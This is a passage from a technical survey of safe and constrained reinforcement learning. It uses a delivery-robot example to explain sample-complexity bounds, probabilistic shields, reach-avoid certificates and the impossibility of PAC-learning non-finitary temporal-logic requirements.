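If the agent learns in a simulator, the owner may care only about the policy it ends up with. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, compare two goals for such a learner. Both require a discounted reward within ε of the constrained optimum. One allows the final policy to miss its constraint by up to ε, and the other allows no violation at all. Apart from logarithmic factors, the learner needs

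SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples if it may miss by ε, and

SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) samples if it may not.

Here ζ is the *slack*, the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the constraint, like ρ above. The first number is the same as for an MDP with no constraint, so a budget with a little tolerance requires almost no extra data. The second matches a lower bound that Vaswani and colleagues prove for every algorithm.

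The extra samples are necessary because a learner with imperfect estimates has to plan for a slightly tighter budget. If the delivery robot plans for a risk of 0.45% instead of 0.5%, it hurries less often and earns 6.9 instead of 7. In the worst case, tightening the constraint by Δ lowers the reward by about Δ/((1 − γ)ζ). To lose no more than ε, the learner can tighten it by only about ε(1 − γ)ζ, so it must estimate how much of the budget a policy uses to that accuracy. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the accuracy, which adds the factor 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²).

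The largest possible slack is 1/(1 − γ), and this factor is the square of the ratio of the largest possible slack to the actual slack. Zero violation therefore takes about 100 times as many samples when the slack is a tenth of the largest possible, and 10,000 times as many when it is a hundredth.

With no slack, the number of samples needed is infinite. "Never enter the stairwell" has no slack because its budget is zero and no policy can have a risk below zero. The owner can enforce that rule without samples by using a transition graph, as in the pruning procedure. Samples are more useful for budgets that leave some slack.

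The simulator in these results lets the learner try any action in any state. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, show that an agent can learn without one. It needs about SAH³/ε² episodes if its final policy may exceed the budget by ε, and about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if that policy may not exceed the budget at all. The policies it tries while learning may still exceed the budget. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves an upper bound on the number of samples needed for zero violation under average reward, and this bound also grows with 1/ζ².

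### Averages and single runs

An expected-cost budget limits the average cost over many runs. Suppose the cost is damage to parcels, and the owner allows an average of 1 unit per trip. A robot that does 1 unit of damage on every trip meets this requirement, and so does a robot that does 100 units on one trip out of 100 and none on the rest. An analysis based only on expected cost cannot distinguish the two robots.

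*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) studies a requirement that does distinguish the two robots, a *chance constraint*, which limits the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a threshold. For example, the owner could allow at most a 0.5% chance of more than 10 units of damage on a trip, a limit that only the first robot meets.

Planning becomes harder, because the ordinary linear program no longer works and the right action may depend on how much damage the robot has already done. Lu and Yi add the remaining damage allowance to the state, so that the learner can compute the probability of exceeding the threshold step by step. They round each cost up and the initial allowance down, which keeps rounding errors on the safe side. The learner needs about

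SA · [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)]

samples, where ρ is now a margin in the probability of exceeding the threshold. They compare the learned policy with the best one that has this margin, and prove a lower bound that matches apart from logarithmic factors. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01, the first term in the brackets is 4 million and the second is 1 million, so most of the data is for learning about reward.

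These results assume a simulator, few possible next states for each action, and a planner that can solve an optimisation problem that may be very hard. If no policy passes the safety test, the algorithm returns "unresolved" instead of a policy.

An owner can also set a budget for each step. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) studies this case, where the robot can't make up for exceeding the budget at one step by staying under it at another. Its algorithm may exceed the budgets while it explores, but the paper bounds the total excess.

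### Risk per step and risk per run

If every action carries some risk, an ordinary shield blocks them all. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) use a shield that blocks only actions that are too likely to lead to a violation. A program computes these probabilities for the important decisions, using only the part of the MDP that matters for safety. In experiments with Pac-Man and service robots, the agents needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn.

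The difficulty with judging each step separately is that small risks add up. Suppose a shield permits any action with a risk of up to 1 in 10,000, and the agent takes that much risk at every step. It survives n steps with probability 0.9999^n:

| Steps | Chance of no violation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

At one step per second, 100,000 steps take about 28 hours. To keep the total risk over that time to 0.5%, the owner would have to set the limit at about 1 in 20 million per step.

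Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the 2020 method comes with no formal guarantee for the whole policy and can violate the requirement in practice. Their own method, the ProbShield that RECREG was up against in the earlier comparison, treats risk as an allowance for the whole run:

1. For each state s, compute β(s), the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. The usual iterative method approaches this number from below and so underestimates the risk. They use methods that give an upper bound.
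2. Add a *safety level* q to each state, which is the risk the agent may still take. It starts at the overall limit p.
3. At each step, let the agent choose how to mix its actions and assign a new safety level to every possible next state. The expected new level must not exceed q, and no state's level may be below its β.
4. Train the agent on this larger MDP with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

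The expected safety level never exceeds p. An unsafe state always has level 1, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most p. This holds for every memoryless policy on the larger MDP, including a partly trained one.

The delivery robot starts a trip with a level of 0.5%. If it hurried with probability 1, it would reach the stairwell 2% of the time. The stairwell has a level of 1, so the expected new level would be at least 2%, which the shield doesn't permit. Hurrying with probability 1/4 uses exactly the 0.5% allowance. On a longer trip with several chances to hurry, the robot could hurry with probability 1/8 at the first chance and save the rest of its allowance for later.

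Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if β is exact, the best policy on the larger MDP is also the best of all policies, including those with memory, whose total risk is at most p. Memory matters because rewards are discounted while risk is not, so the best policy may depend on the past. The safety level records what the agent needs to remember. If β is only an upper bound, the reward approaches the optimum as the bound tightens, provided some policy has a risk strictly below p.

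The method needs the transition probabilities for everything relevant to safety, which is much more than the graph an ordinary shield needs. It guarantees only that the larger MDP contains an optimal policy, which a neural network may not find.

In their experiments, they trained agents with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on a media-streaming task, four grid worlds with bombs or lava, and Pac-Man. The shield for Pac-Man had more than 100,000 states even though it ignored the coins. The shielded agents kept to the limit throughout training and earned close to the maximum reward in all four grid worlds. They learned more slowly than unshielded agents, especially where the direct route was too close to lava. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two common algorithms for expected-cost budgets, appeared to learn the constraint but earned much less reward.

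The limit applies to each episode, so risk still accumulates over repeated episodes. In the lava worlds, the limit was 1% per episode, and training took 200,000 steps in episodes of at most 600 steps, so there were at least 333 episodes. An agent that took the full 1% risk in every episode would have about a 96% chance of falling into the lava at least once during training.

### Certificates for reaching a goal

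A robot may also have to *reach* something with a minimum probability. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a warehouse vehicle that must get to a loading dock without hitting anyone, with probability at least p, while using as little battery as possible. They define a *reach-avoid certificate*, a number that is never higher than a policy's true probability of success, so a policy meets the requirement if its certificate is at least p.

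They compute the certificate with a discounted recursion, so it gets smaller the longer the journey takes. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always reaches the dock in exactly 100 steps has a certificate of only 0.99^100, or about 37%, so an owner who required at least 50% would reject it even though it never fails.

Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the certificate by the average of γ^T over successful runs, where T is the number of steps to the goal. This gives the correct 100% in the example, but in general the corrected number is an estimate and can be higher than the true probability. Their algorithm, RAPCPO, uses the corrected number during training, so its policies aren't automatically certified to meet the required probability. An engineer could test a finished policy with the uncorrected certificate, but in large environments that certificate is also an estimate, made by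 a neural network.

The optimality result is also weaker than the one for the 2025 shield. RAPCPO converges with probability one to policies that are locally optimal for the substitute objective. Small changes to such a policy do not improve it, but a very different policy might use far less battery.

In simulations with p = 0.5, RAPCPO reached the goal in 78% of runs in a navigation task and 89% in a flight task. With the same amount of training, an earlier method, RC-PPO, reached it in 62% and 74%. On a hopping robot with random disturbances, raising p to 0.8 or more increased the cost sharply but improved the success rate only slightly.

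## The impossibility theorem for unknown environments, 2021

The budget-learning algorithms need no map of the building, but most of them rely on trips with a fixed number of steps or on a discount that makes the distant future negligible. "Keep coming back to inspect" has no step limit and no discount, and the 2018 learner of Křetínský and colleagues needed both the transition graph and p_min to handle such requirements. In 2021, two groups studied an agent that knows neither the graph nor p_min. It gets no reward for packing and only has to find a policy with the highest possible probability of meeting its requirement. The guarantee covers only the final policy, so falls during training don't count.

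### Turning requirements into rewards

Standard learning algorithms such as Q-learning maximise reward, so the obvious approach is to reward the agent for meeting its requirement. In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) translated the formula into an automaton that reads the run step by step, and added the automaton's state to the agent's own. The automaton has one or more pairs, each made up of a good set and a bad set of states. It accepts a run if, for some pair, the run visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. The agent receives a reward in the good set of one pair and a penalty in that pair's bad set, learns the best policy, and then does the same for the next pair. Sadigh and colleagues stated a theorem that if any policy meets the requirement with probability one, this method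 finds such a policy, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, refuted this with small counterexamples. Suppose the warehouse robot must eventually stay permanently in either the east bay or the west bay. From the hall, its only action takes it to either bay with equal probability. If it tries to leave a bay, it returns to the hall half the time and otherwise falls down the stairs. The robot can meet the requirement with probability one by staying in whichever bay it reaches, but each pair rewards only one bay. A robot rewarded only in the east bay loses no reward by leaving the west bay. Starting from the hall, a robot that does so ends up in the east bay two times in three and falls down the stairs otherwise.

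Rewards can also favour frequent inspections over reliable ones. A robot that always inspects at every tenth step averages 0.1 inspections per step. A robot with a 50% chance of inspecting at every step and a 50% chance of never inspecting averages 0.5. The second robot gets more reward, but it has only a 50% chance of meeting the requirement "keep coming back to inspect".

Hahn and colleagues use a different automaton and a different reward. Their automaton turns any omega-regular requirement into a recurrence requirement. After each inspection, the run ends with probability 1 − ζ, and the agent receives a reward of 1 when it ends. A robot that inspects infinitely often collects this reward with probability one, however rare its inspections are. A robot that stops after a few inspections may also collect it, but this is unlikely if ζ is close to 1.

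How close ζ must be to 1 depends on the environment. Hahn and colleagues show that (1 − ζ)·f < d is enough, where f is the largest expected number of inspections that any memoryless policy makes before it settles into its long-run behaviour, and d is the gap in success probability between the best policy and the next best. An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities doesn't know f or d either.

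If some policy can meet the requirement with probability one, every ζ gives the right answer in theory, but a learner may still need a high ζ in practice. In one test, the agent chose between a chain of states with many inspections along the way but none at the end, and a chain with inspections only at the end. With a low ζ, Q-learning had not distinguished the two chains after 20,000 episodes. Its estimate for the wrong chain fell to the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* that with a high ζ the agent collects its reward very late, so training needs long episodes.

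### A discount that depends on the gate

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reward the agent throughout the run and use two discount factors. At each inspection, the agent receives 1 − γ_B, and all later rewards are discounted by γ_B. At every other step, it receives nothing, and later rewards are discounted by γ, which is much closer to 1. If γ were exactly 1, a run with b inspections would earn a total of 1 − γ_B^b, and a run with infinitely many would earn 1. As both factors approach 1, with 1 − γ shrinking faster than 1 − γ_B, the total reward for any finite number of inspections tends to 0, so the expected total reward of a policy tends to the probability that it inspects infinitely often.

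For any fixed γ, however, the robot loses value while it waits. Suppose it is at a gate that opens with probability p at each step and leads to an inspection point where it can stay forever. It can wait, or it can hurry round another way, which takes it there in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise down the stairs. Waiting meets the requirement with probability one for every p above zero, so it is always the better policy. But its discounted value V satisfies V = γ(p + (1 − p)V), which gives

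V = γp / (1 − γ(1 − p)),

while hurrying is worth 0.9γ. With γ = 0.99, hurrying is worth 0.891, and the value of waiting depends on the gate:

| Chance that the gate opens per step | Value of waiting at γ = 0.99 | Discount factor needed for the right choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.908 | Above 0.9877 |
| 0.01 | 0.497 | Above 0.9989 |
| 0.001 | 0.090 | Above 0.99989 |

The robot waits if the gate opens one time in ten, but hurries if the gate opens one time in a hundred. It chooses correctly only if 1 − γ is below p/(9(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the gate opens, and p is unknown. Every environment has a suitable γ below 1, so the method works if the designer happens to set γ high enough, but the designer has no way to know how high that is.

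### No discounted reward works everywhere

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a better reward could avoid this problem. They let the designer see the states, the actions, the starting state and the requirement, but not the transition probabilities. They then proved that no discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history, preserves optimality for a reachability requirement in every environment. The gate and the shortcut are enough to show why:

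1. Suppose that hurrying always succeeds and the gate never opens. Hurrying must then earn more than waiting, by some amount ε.
2. Because of the discount, there is some number of steps t after which all remaining rewards together are worth at most ε/2.
3. Now let the gate open, but so rarely that it almost certainly stays shut for the first t steps. This raises the value of waiting by little more than ε/2, so hurrying still earns more.
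4. Finally, let hurrying fail with a probability so small that it still earns more. Waiting now meets the requirement with probability one and hurrying does not, so the reward favours the wrong policy.

The same argument works for safety requirements. Mean payoff avoids the problem for both kinds of requirement. For example, if the robot earns 0 at each step until its first inspection and 1 at every step from then on, its expected mean payoff equals the probability that it ever inspects.

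The requirement "keep coming back to inspect" is harder to express as a mean payoff. If a finite automaton assigns the rewards and reads only whether the robot is inspecting, a robot that inspects once in a billion steps earns almost the same as one that never inspects. A risky policy that inspects often can therefore earn more than a reliable one that inspects rarely. Alur and colleagues left open whether rewards designed for a particular set of states could do better. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) translates every omega-regular requirement into mean payoff while preserving optimality, and gives an algorithm that learns an optimal policy in the limit.

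A guarantee in the limit doesn't establish when the policy is good enough to use. A guarantee after a bounded number of samples is difficult because a tiny change in a transition probability can completely change the outcome of an infinite run. A robot patrolling a balcony is safe forever if it has no risk of falling, but if the risk is one in a billion at each step, it eventually falls with probability one. At one step per second, that risk adds up to less than 0.01% over a day, so an owner with a short horizon could ignore it. Over an infinite run, however, it determines whether the robot stays safe, and no finite number of samples can show that the risk is exactly zero.

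Alur and colleagues give an environment that can be changed by an arbitrarily small amount so that every policy optimal for a safety requirement in the changed environment fails with probability one in the original. With discounted reward, by contrast, a small enough error in the probabilities causes only a small loss. They use this difference to prove that no step-by-step translation of safety into discounted reward is robust. A translation is robust if any policy close enough to optimal for the reward is also close to optimal for the requirement. They also prove that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for safety requirements in general.

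### Two buildings that produce the same data

In concurrent work, Yang and colleagues showed that an agent can learn to meet a temporal-logic requirement with a PAC guarantee in every environment if and only if the requirement is finitary.

The proof uses pairs of environments that are hard to tell apart. Suppose the robot must pull either a red lever or a blue lever at each step. In one building, each pull of the red lever takes it to the inspection point with probability p, and each pull of the blue lever drops it into the stairwell with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. In the other building, the colours are swapped. The requirement is to inspect at some time, which the robot can achieve with probability one in either building by always pulling the lever that leads to the inspection point.

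Until some pull has an effect, both buildings produce the same data. After N samples, the probability that the robot has seen no effect is at least (1 − p)^N. In that case, it must choose a policy without knowing which building it is in.

Any policy's success probabilities in the two buildings add up to 1, because the pull that finally has an effect leads to the inspection point in one building and to the stairwell in the other. If ε is below 1/2, no policy can be within ε of the best in both. So in at least one of the buildings, a learner that has seen no effect has at most an even chance of returning a good policy. Its total probability of failure there is at least ½(1 − p)^N. To keep this down to δ, it needs

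N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, the bound is about 1,600 samples for p = 0.001 and 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. It grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed number of samples is enough for every building. The robot can't tell from its data how many samples it needs, because a thousand pulls without effect are consistent with p = 0.000001 and with much smaller values. More computing power doesn't help, and neither does a simulator in which the learner can try any action in any state.

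A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot has to inspect within ten steps and p is 0.000001, even the correct lever succeeds in only about one in 100,000 ten-step runs, so choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference. Missing an effect because it is too rare to appear in the samples therefore has little effect on the chance of meeting the deadline. Without a deadline, the robot keeps pulling until the effect occurs, so the choice of lever matters however small p is.

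To show that every finitary requirement is learnable, Yang and colleagues let an automaton follow the first H steps and pay the agent 1 if it meets the requirement. An existing algorithm for tasks of fixed length then needs roughly

(|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε) · log(1/δ)

samples, where |S| counts combinations of an environment state and an automaton state. This doesn't depend on p, but it can still be an enormous number. An owner who replaces "never enter the stairwell" with "stay out of the stairwell for the next million steps" has a learnable requirement, but H³ alone is then 10^18. The automaton can also be very large, since its size may grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

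### Runs that can always change

The lever argument covers "inspect at some time". Yang and colleagues extend it to every other non-finitary requirement by using what they call an *uncommittable* word. This is a run that ends in an endless loop, but where leaving the loop for a fixed ending, after any number of repetitions, could change the run from acceptable to unacceptable, or the reverse.

| Requirement | Loop | If the loop continues forever | Ending that changes the result |
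|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter the stairwell | Pack | Acceptable | Fall down the stairs |
| Inspect at some time | Pack | Unacceptable | Inspect once |
| Keep coming back to inspect | Pack, then inspect | Acceptable | Pack forever |
| End up at the inspection point for good | Stay there | Acceptable | Return to the desk and pack forever |
| Inspect within ten steps | None | – | – |

One can build a pair of twin buildings from any such run. The robot goes round the loop while it pulls levers without effect. One exit continues the loop forever, and the other leads to the ending. The run is acceptable exactly when the robot leaves by the correct exit. Meeting the requirement is therefore as hard as reaching the inspection point in the first example, and the same lower bound applies.

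The last step is to show that every non-finitary requirement has an uncommittable run. Take an automaton that checks the requirement, and suppose no run can get from an accepting cycle to a rejecting one. Then a run is certain to fulfil the requirement once it enters an accepting cycle, which happens after finitely many steps, so this is a reachability requirement. Similarly, if no run can get from a rejecting cycle to an accepting one, every violation is certain after finitely many steps, so this is a safety requirement. A requirement that is both is finitary, so for any other requirement a run can get from one kind of cycle to the other in at least one direction. The proof by Alur and colleagues uses a single safety requirement as its counterexample, whereas this one covers each non-finitary formula separately.

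Yang and colleagues also tested 15 algorithms, which combined five reward translations from the work of Sadigh, Hahn and Bozkurt with three standard learning methods. In the lever environment, they used five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. They counted a policy as near-optimal if its success probability was within 0.1 of the best. The chance of learning such a policy rose towards 1 as the number of samples increased, but smaller values of p required more samples.

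The paper describes the number of samples needed for a 90% chance as growing exponentially. This seems to be because each value chosen for p is about a third of the one before. The lower bound grows only in proportion to 1/p, from 16 samples to about 1,600 over the same range. Tests in a grid world with sticky squares and traps gave similar results. The tests confirm that existing algorithms need more data when p is small, but only the proof rules out a better algorithm.

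### Continuity

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, give a condition that covers rewards as well as requirements. An objective, in their paper, is a function that assigns a number to every run. It is *uniformly continuous* if, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other.

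Every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. The learner picks a horizon at which the remaining uncertainty about a run's value is a small fraction of ε, and scores each run as if it continued in some fixed way beyond that horizon. It then treats the whole history so far as its state and solves a task of fixed length. If a program can compute the objective to any desired accuracy, a program can also compute the horizon, so the learner needs only bounded computation and a bounded number of samples.

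Discounted reward meets this condition. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rewards after step H add at most γ^H/(1 − γ) to the total. With γ = 0.99, this is less than 0.1 when H = 688. "Never enter the stairwell" does not meet the condition, because a robot can pack for any number of steps and then fall, which changes the value from 1 to 0. "Inspect at some time" also fails, since its value can change from 0 to 1 after any number of steps. A requirement's value is always 0 or 1, so it is uniformly continuous only if, for some fixed H, the first H steps always determine that value, which is the definition of finitary.

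Continuity is sufficient for learning but not necessary. For example, suppose every run is acceptable except the one in which the robot packs once and inspects, packs twice and inspects, and so on forever. This objective is not continuous, because a run can follow that pattern for any number of steps and then depart from it. But any memoryless policy avoids this run with probability one, so the agent can succeed without learning anything. A lack of continuity therefore doesn't prove that "always" and "eventually" are not learnable, so the proof has to use the twin buildings.

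The 2023 theorem also applies to the reward that Bozkurt and colleagues use in place of a requirement, as long as both discount factors are fixed. An agent can therefore have a PAC guarantee for this reward and still do badly on the requirement. At the gate that opens one time in a hundred, with γ = 0.99, a robot with this guarantee hurries and so falls down the stairs one time in ten, although waiting would have met the requirement with probability one.

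Another learnable substitute is *geometric LTL*, in which each "always" or "eventually" expires with a fixed probability at every step. With an expiry probability of 0.001, "never enter the stairwell" covers about 1,000 steps on average. In their proof, Yang and colleagues use a horizon of about 4,600 steps for this formula at ε = 0.01, but 4.6 million steps for a formula with two such operators.

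### Why shields are still possible

Safety requirements are the easiest to enforce with a shield, yet they are not PAC-learnable. These results are compatible because the shield's designer knows the transition graph from the start. The twin buildings have different graphs, since only the blue lever can lead to the stairwell in one and only the red lever in the other. An owner with the correct graph can block the dangerous lever before the first pull, whatever the value of p. The lower bound still applies to an agent that must learn the graph before building its own shield.

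Knowing the graph helps less when no policy can meet the requirement with probability one. Suppose each lever can lead to either place. One lever leads to the inspection point with probability 2p and to the stairwell with probability p, and the other has these probabilities reversed. The twin buildings now have the same graph, and an ordinary shield would block both levers, even though the better lever succeeds two times in three and the worse one only one time in three. The robot again needs a number of samples proportional to 1/p to find out which lever is better, so it also needs prior knowledge about the probabilities, such as p_min.

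## Knowledge that restores the guarantee, from 2022

Every learner fails in the twin-buildings example because the decisive event can be arbitrarily rare. If the owner can put a lower bound on that event's probability, a bounded number of samples is again enough, even for a requirement with no deadline.

Some learners that rely on such knowledge predate the 2021 proof. Fu and Topcu's 2014 learner needs the transition graph, according to *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023). It also needs more samples as the time horizon grows (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2025, *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*), so it doesn't suit requirements without a horizon. Brázdil and colleagues (2014) and Ashok and colleagues (2019) dropped the horizon and gave the learner p_min instead.

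### What p_min is for

Ashok's method, which Palasamudram and colleagues also use, keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best chance of reaching the goal. Suppose the robot has pulled a lever 1,000 times, and the lever led to the inspection point 300 times and to the stairwell 700 times. Each frequency is within 0.043 of the true probability with 95% confidence. The learner subtracts 0.043 from both frequencies, which leaves 0.086 of the probability unassigned. It gets a lower bound of 0.257 by counting that remainder as failure and an upper bound of 0.343 by counting it as success. The gap between the bounds shrinks as the robot pulls the lever more times.

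The upper and lower bounds may never meet if the robot can walk in circles. Suppose another lever leads to the inspection point half the time and otherwise to a basement with two rooms and no exit. The upper bound for each room starts at 1 and stays there, because the robot can always walk to the other room, whose upper bound is also 1. The upper bound for the lever therefore stays at 1, although the lever's true value is 0.5.

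To correct this, the learner has to recognise that the basement is a dead end, which the graph would show. Without the graph, the learner must try every action in the basement enough times that any exit would almost certainly have appeared. For a failure probability δ, that number is ln(δ)/ln(1 − p_min), the formula that gave the 459 hurried trips at the start.

### From any requirement to reachability

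Once the learner has the graph, it can turn any omega-regular requirement into a reachability requirement. Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, describe the reduction, which has three steps:

1. Translate the requirement into a deterministic automaton and add the automaton's state to the environment's.
2. Find the set X of combined states from which some policy meets the requirement with probability one. This takes only the graph, and fast algorithms exist for it.
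3. Learn the policy with the highest probability of reaching X. Once in X, switch to the policy from step 2.

This works because, with probability 1, a run that meets the requirement ends in an end component where the robot could go on meeting it forever, and every such component lies inside X. So the chance of meeting the requirement is at most the chance of reaching X, and the switch in step 3 achieves that chance. For example, if the robot starts outside the warehouse and each way in carries some risk of a fall, the requirement "keep coming back to inspect" becomes "get inside".

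As a shortcut for step 2, Majumdar and colleagues accept a maximal end component only if the automaton allows infinitely many visits to every state in it. As printed, this test gives the wrong answer for the building with two wings, where the robot must eventually stop using the hall. The building is a single end component that contains the hall, so the test rejects all of it, although the robot can succeed with probability one by staying in either wing. The set X from step 2, by contrast, contains the whole building.

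### Recurrence time

Perez and colleagues replace p_min with a direct measure of how long a robot's long-run behaviour takes to show. Under a fixed memoryless policy, a run almost surely ends up in a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The *ε-recurrence time* T is the smallest number of steps in which the run visits every state of such a set twice with probability at least 1 − ε. For an MDP, T is the largest value over all deterministic memoryless policies. If a lever works once in 1,000 pulls, T is about 3,000 steps at ε = 0.05, and if it works once in a million, T is about 3 million.

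An owner who knows T can test a finished policy by estimating the probability that it satisfies the requirement. With ε = 0.05, 738 runs of T steps each are enough to get within 0.1 of the true probability with 95% confidence. For each run, the owner draws the graph of the transitions that occurred and checks whether the set of states where the run ended up satisfies the requirement. The estimate is the share of runs that pass this check.

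To find a good policy in the first place, Perez and colleagues use an algorithm called ω-PAC. It treats an action in a state as known after k tries and assumes that every other action leads straight to success. It computes the best policy under this assumption, follows it for T steps from the start, updates its data and repeats. As with OptCMDP, this optimism makes the robot explore. The algorithm stops when it knows all the actions in every state that its policy can reach within T steps. With

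k = |S|²T² · ln(2|S||A|/δ) / (2ε²),

the final policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ.

In one test, a robot on a small grid had to keep visiting two cells without entering a trap. The problem had 12 combined states and four actions, with T = 19, ε = 1/20 and δ = 1/10. For these values, the formula requires about 71 million tries of each action in each state, and it guarantees only a success probability within 0.3 of the best. The program took about 40 minutes, and every observed run ended with an optimal policy. In a second test, a much smaller k was usually enough. Perez and colleagues suggest that the formula requires far more data than the algorithm needs.

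An owner who knows only p_min can still bound the recurrence time, since

T ≤ 2|S| · ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^|S|).

The smallest transition probability on the grid is 0.2, so this bound is about 22 billion steps, compared with the true value of 19. Because k grows with the square of T, the robot would have to try each action about 10^26 times, so the guarantee, though still valid, would be unusable.

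The definition also has the drawback that the slowest policy determines T, even if nobody would want to follow it. A jammed door that gives way once in a million pushes raises T into the millions, although the robot can do its job without touching the door.

### Expected distance to the goal

Svoboda and colleagues consider only optimal policies. They define a policy's *expected conditional distance* (ECD) as the average number of steps until the robot reaches its goal, counting runs that never reach it as zero. A robot that arrives after 100 steps half the time, and otherwise never, has an ECD of 50, although the name might suggest 100. An MDP's ECD is the smallest ECD among its optimal policies, so the jammed door matters only if the best route goes through it.

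If a policy's ECD is ℓ, the chance that the robot reaches its goal after more than H steps is at most ℓ/H, by Markov's inequality. With ℓ = 50 and H = 1,000, the robot arrives late in at most 5% of runs. The learner can replace "reach the goal at some time" with "reach it within 1,000 steps", a finitary requirement and so learnable. Svoboda and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed is polynomial in ℓ, 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states, actions and goal states.

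They also prove that the number of mistakes must grow with ℓ. In their example, the robot walks for ℓ − 1 steps on average before reaching two doors, one to the goal and one to a dead end. Until it gets there, it can only guess which door is right. They say this holds even if the learner knows the graph, but their graph shows only which places connect, not which action leads where. With the graph Křetínský and colleagues assume, the robot would know the right door from the start.

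ℓ can be enormous in small environments. If the robot has to succeed at three steps in a row, each with probability 0.1, and every failure sends it back to the start, it needs more than 1,000 steps on average.

The owner may choose ℓ without knowing anything about the environment. If ℓ is at least the true ECD, the learner finds a policy close to the best of all. If ℓ is lower, the learner finds one close to the best *among policies with an ECD of at most ℓ*. For example, a robot that always waits at the gate that opens one time in a hundred needs 100 steps on average. With ℓ = 50, it would have to hurry in some runs and accept some falls, although waiting never fails. Svoboda and colleagues therefore call ℓ an external parameter that assumes nothing about the environment. In their 2026 paper with Palasamudram, they list it among the parameters that are typically unknown. Both descriptions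 are right, because the owner can set ℓ as a limit on acceptable journeys without knowing the building, but must know something about the building to be sure that ℓ is high enough for the original guarantee.

*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) extends the idea to games in which one player tries to reach a goal and the other tries to prevent it. The learners stop the game after 2(L + 1)/ε steps, where L is the game's version of the ECD. The two players don't share their observations or their learning algorithm, but both must try to learn. If the second player could sabotage training, it might let the first player reach the goal immediately in every practice game, which it would never do in a real one, and the first player would learn nothing.

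### Regret over many episodes

Majumdar and colleagues measure what the robot loses while it learns as regret, defined here as the total shortfall over K episodes in the probability of success instead of in reward. Their algorithm keeps this regret to about √K, apart from logarithmic factors, with probability at least 1 − δ. It is the first of its kind for temporal-logic requirements without a deadline.

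The algorithm first uses p_min to learn the graph, then reduces the requirement to reaching good states while avoiding bad ones. Like OptCMDP, it follows the best policy for the most favourable model that fits the data. A bad policy might leave the robot wandering forever, so each episode has a deadline. Episode k's deadline is the number of steps after which the robot, in the favourable model, has at most about a 1/√k chance of still not having reached the goal. If the robot enters a bad state, the program returns it to the start. The proof shows that the number of episodes that overrun their deadlines also grows only like √K.

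In experiments on a 6×6 grid, the algorithm found an optimal policy within the first few episodes. On a smaller grid, it converged much faster than ω-PAC. Majumdar and colleagues attribute the difference to their algorithm's use of partial data, since ω-PAC ignores its data on an action until it has tried that action k times.

The proved bound is much weaker than these results. It depends on the longest deadline so far, which the owner can see as the robot learns. If that deadline is 100 steps on the 6×6 grid and δ = 0.1, the bound on regret is larger than K for nearly the first two billion episodes. No learner's regret can exceed K, so the bound gives no information until then.

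The experiments also gave the robot the graph. Majumdar and colleagues describe their graph-learning phase as polynomial, but their bound on its length grows roughly as 1/p_min^(4|S|), which is exponential in the number of states. For the four-place warehouse with four actions, p_min = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the bound exceeds 10^23 steps. Most of the bound comes from the steps needed to reach each place often enough, which a learner that can start anywhere avoids.

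### Learning without being told anything

Two results need no prior knowledge but hold only in the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, by Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), contains the earlier one, the translation into mean payoff, and shows that the reward needs memory. For example, if the robot must inspect exactly once, a reward that depends only on the current step gives the same long-run average whether the robot inspects once or never.

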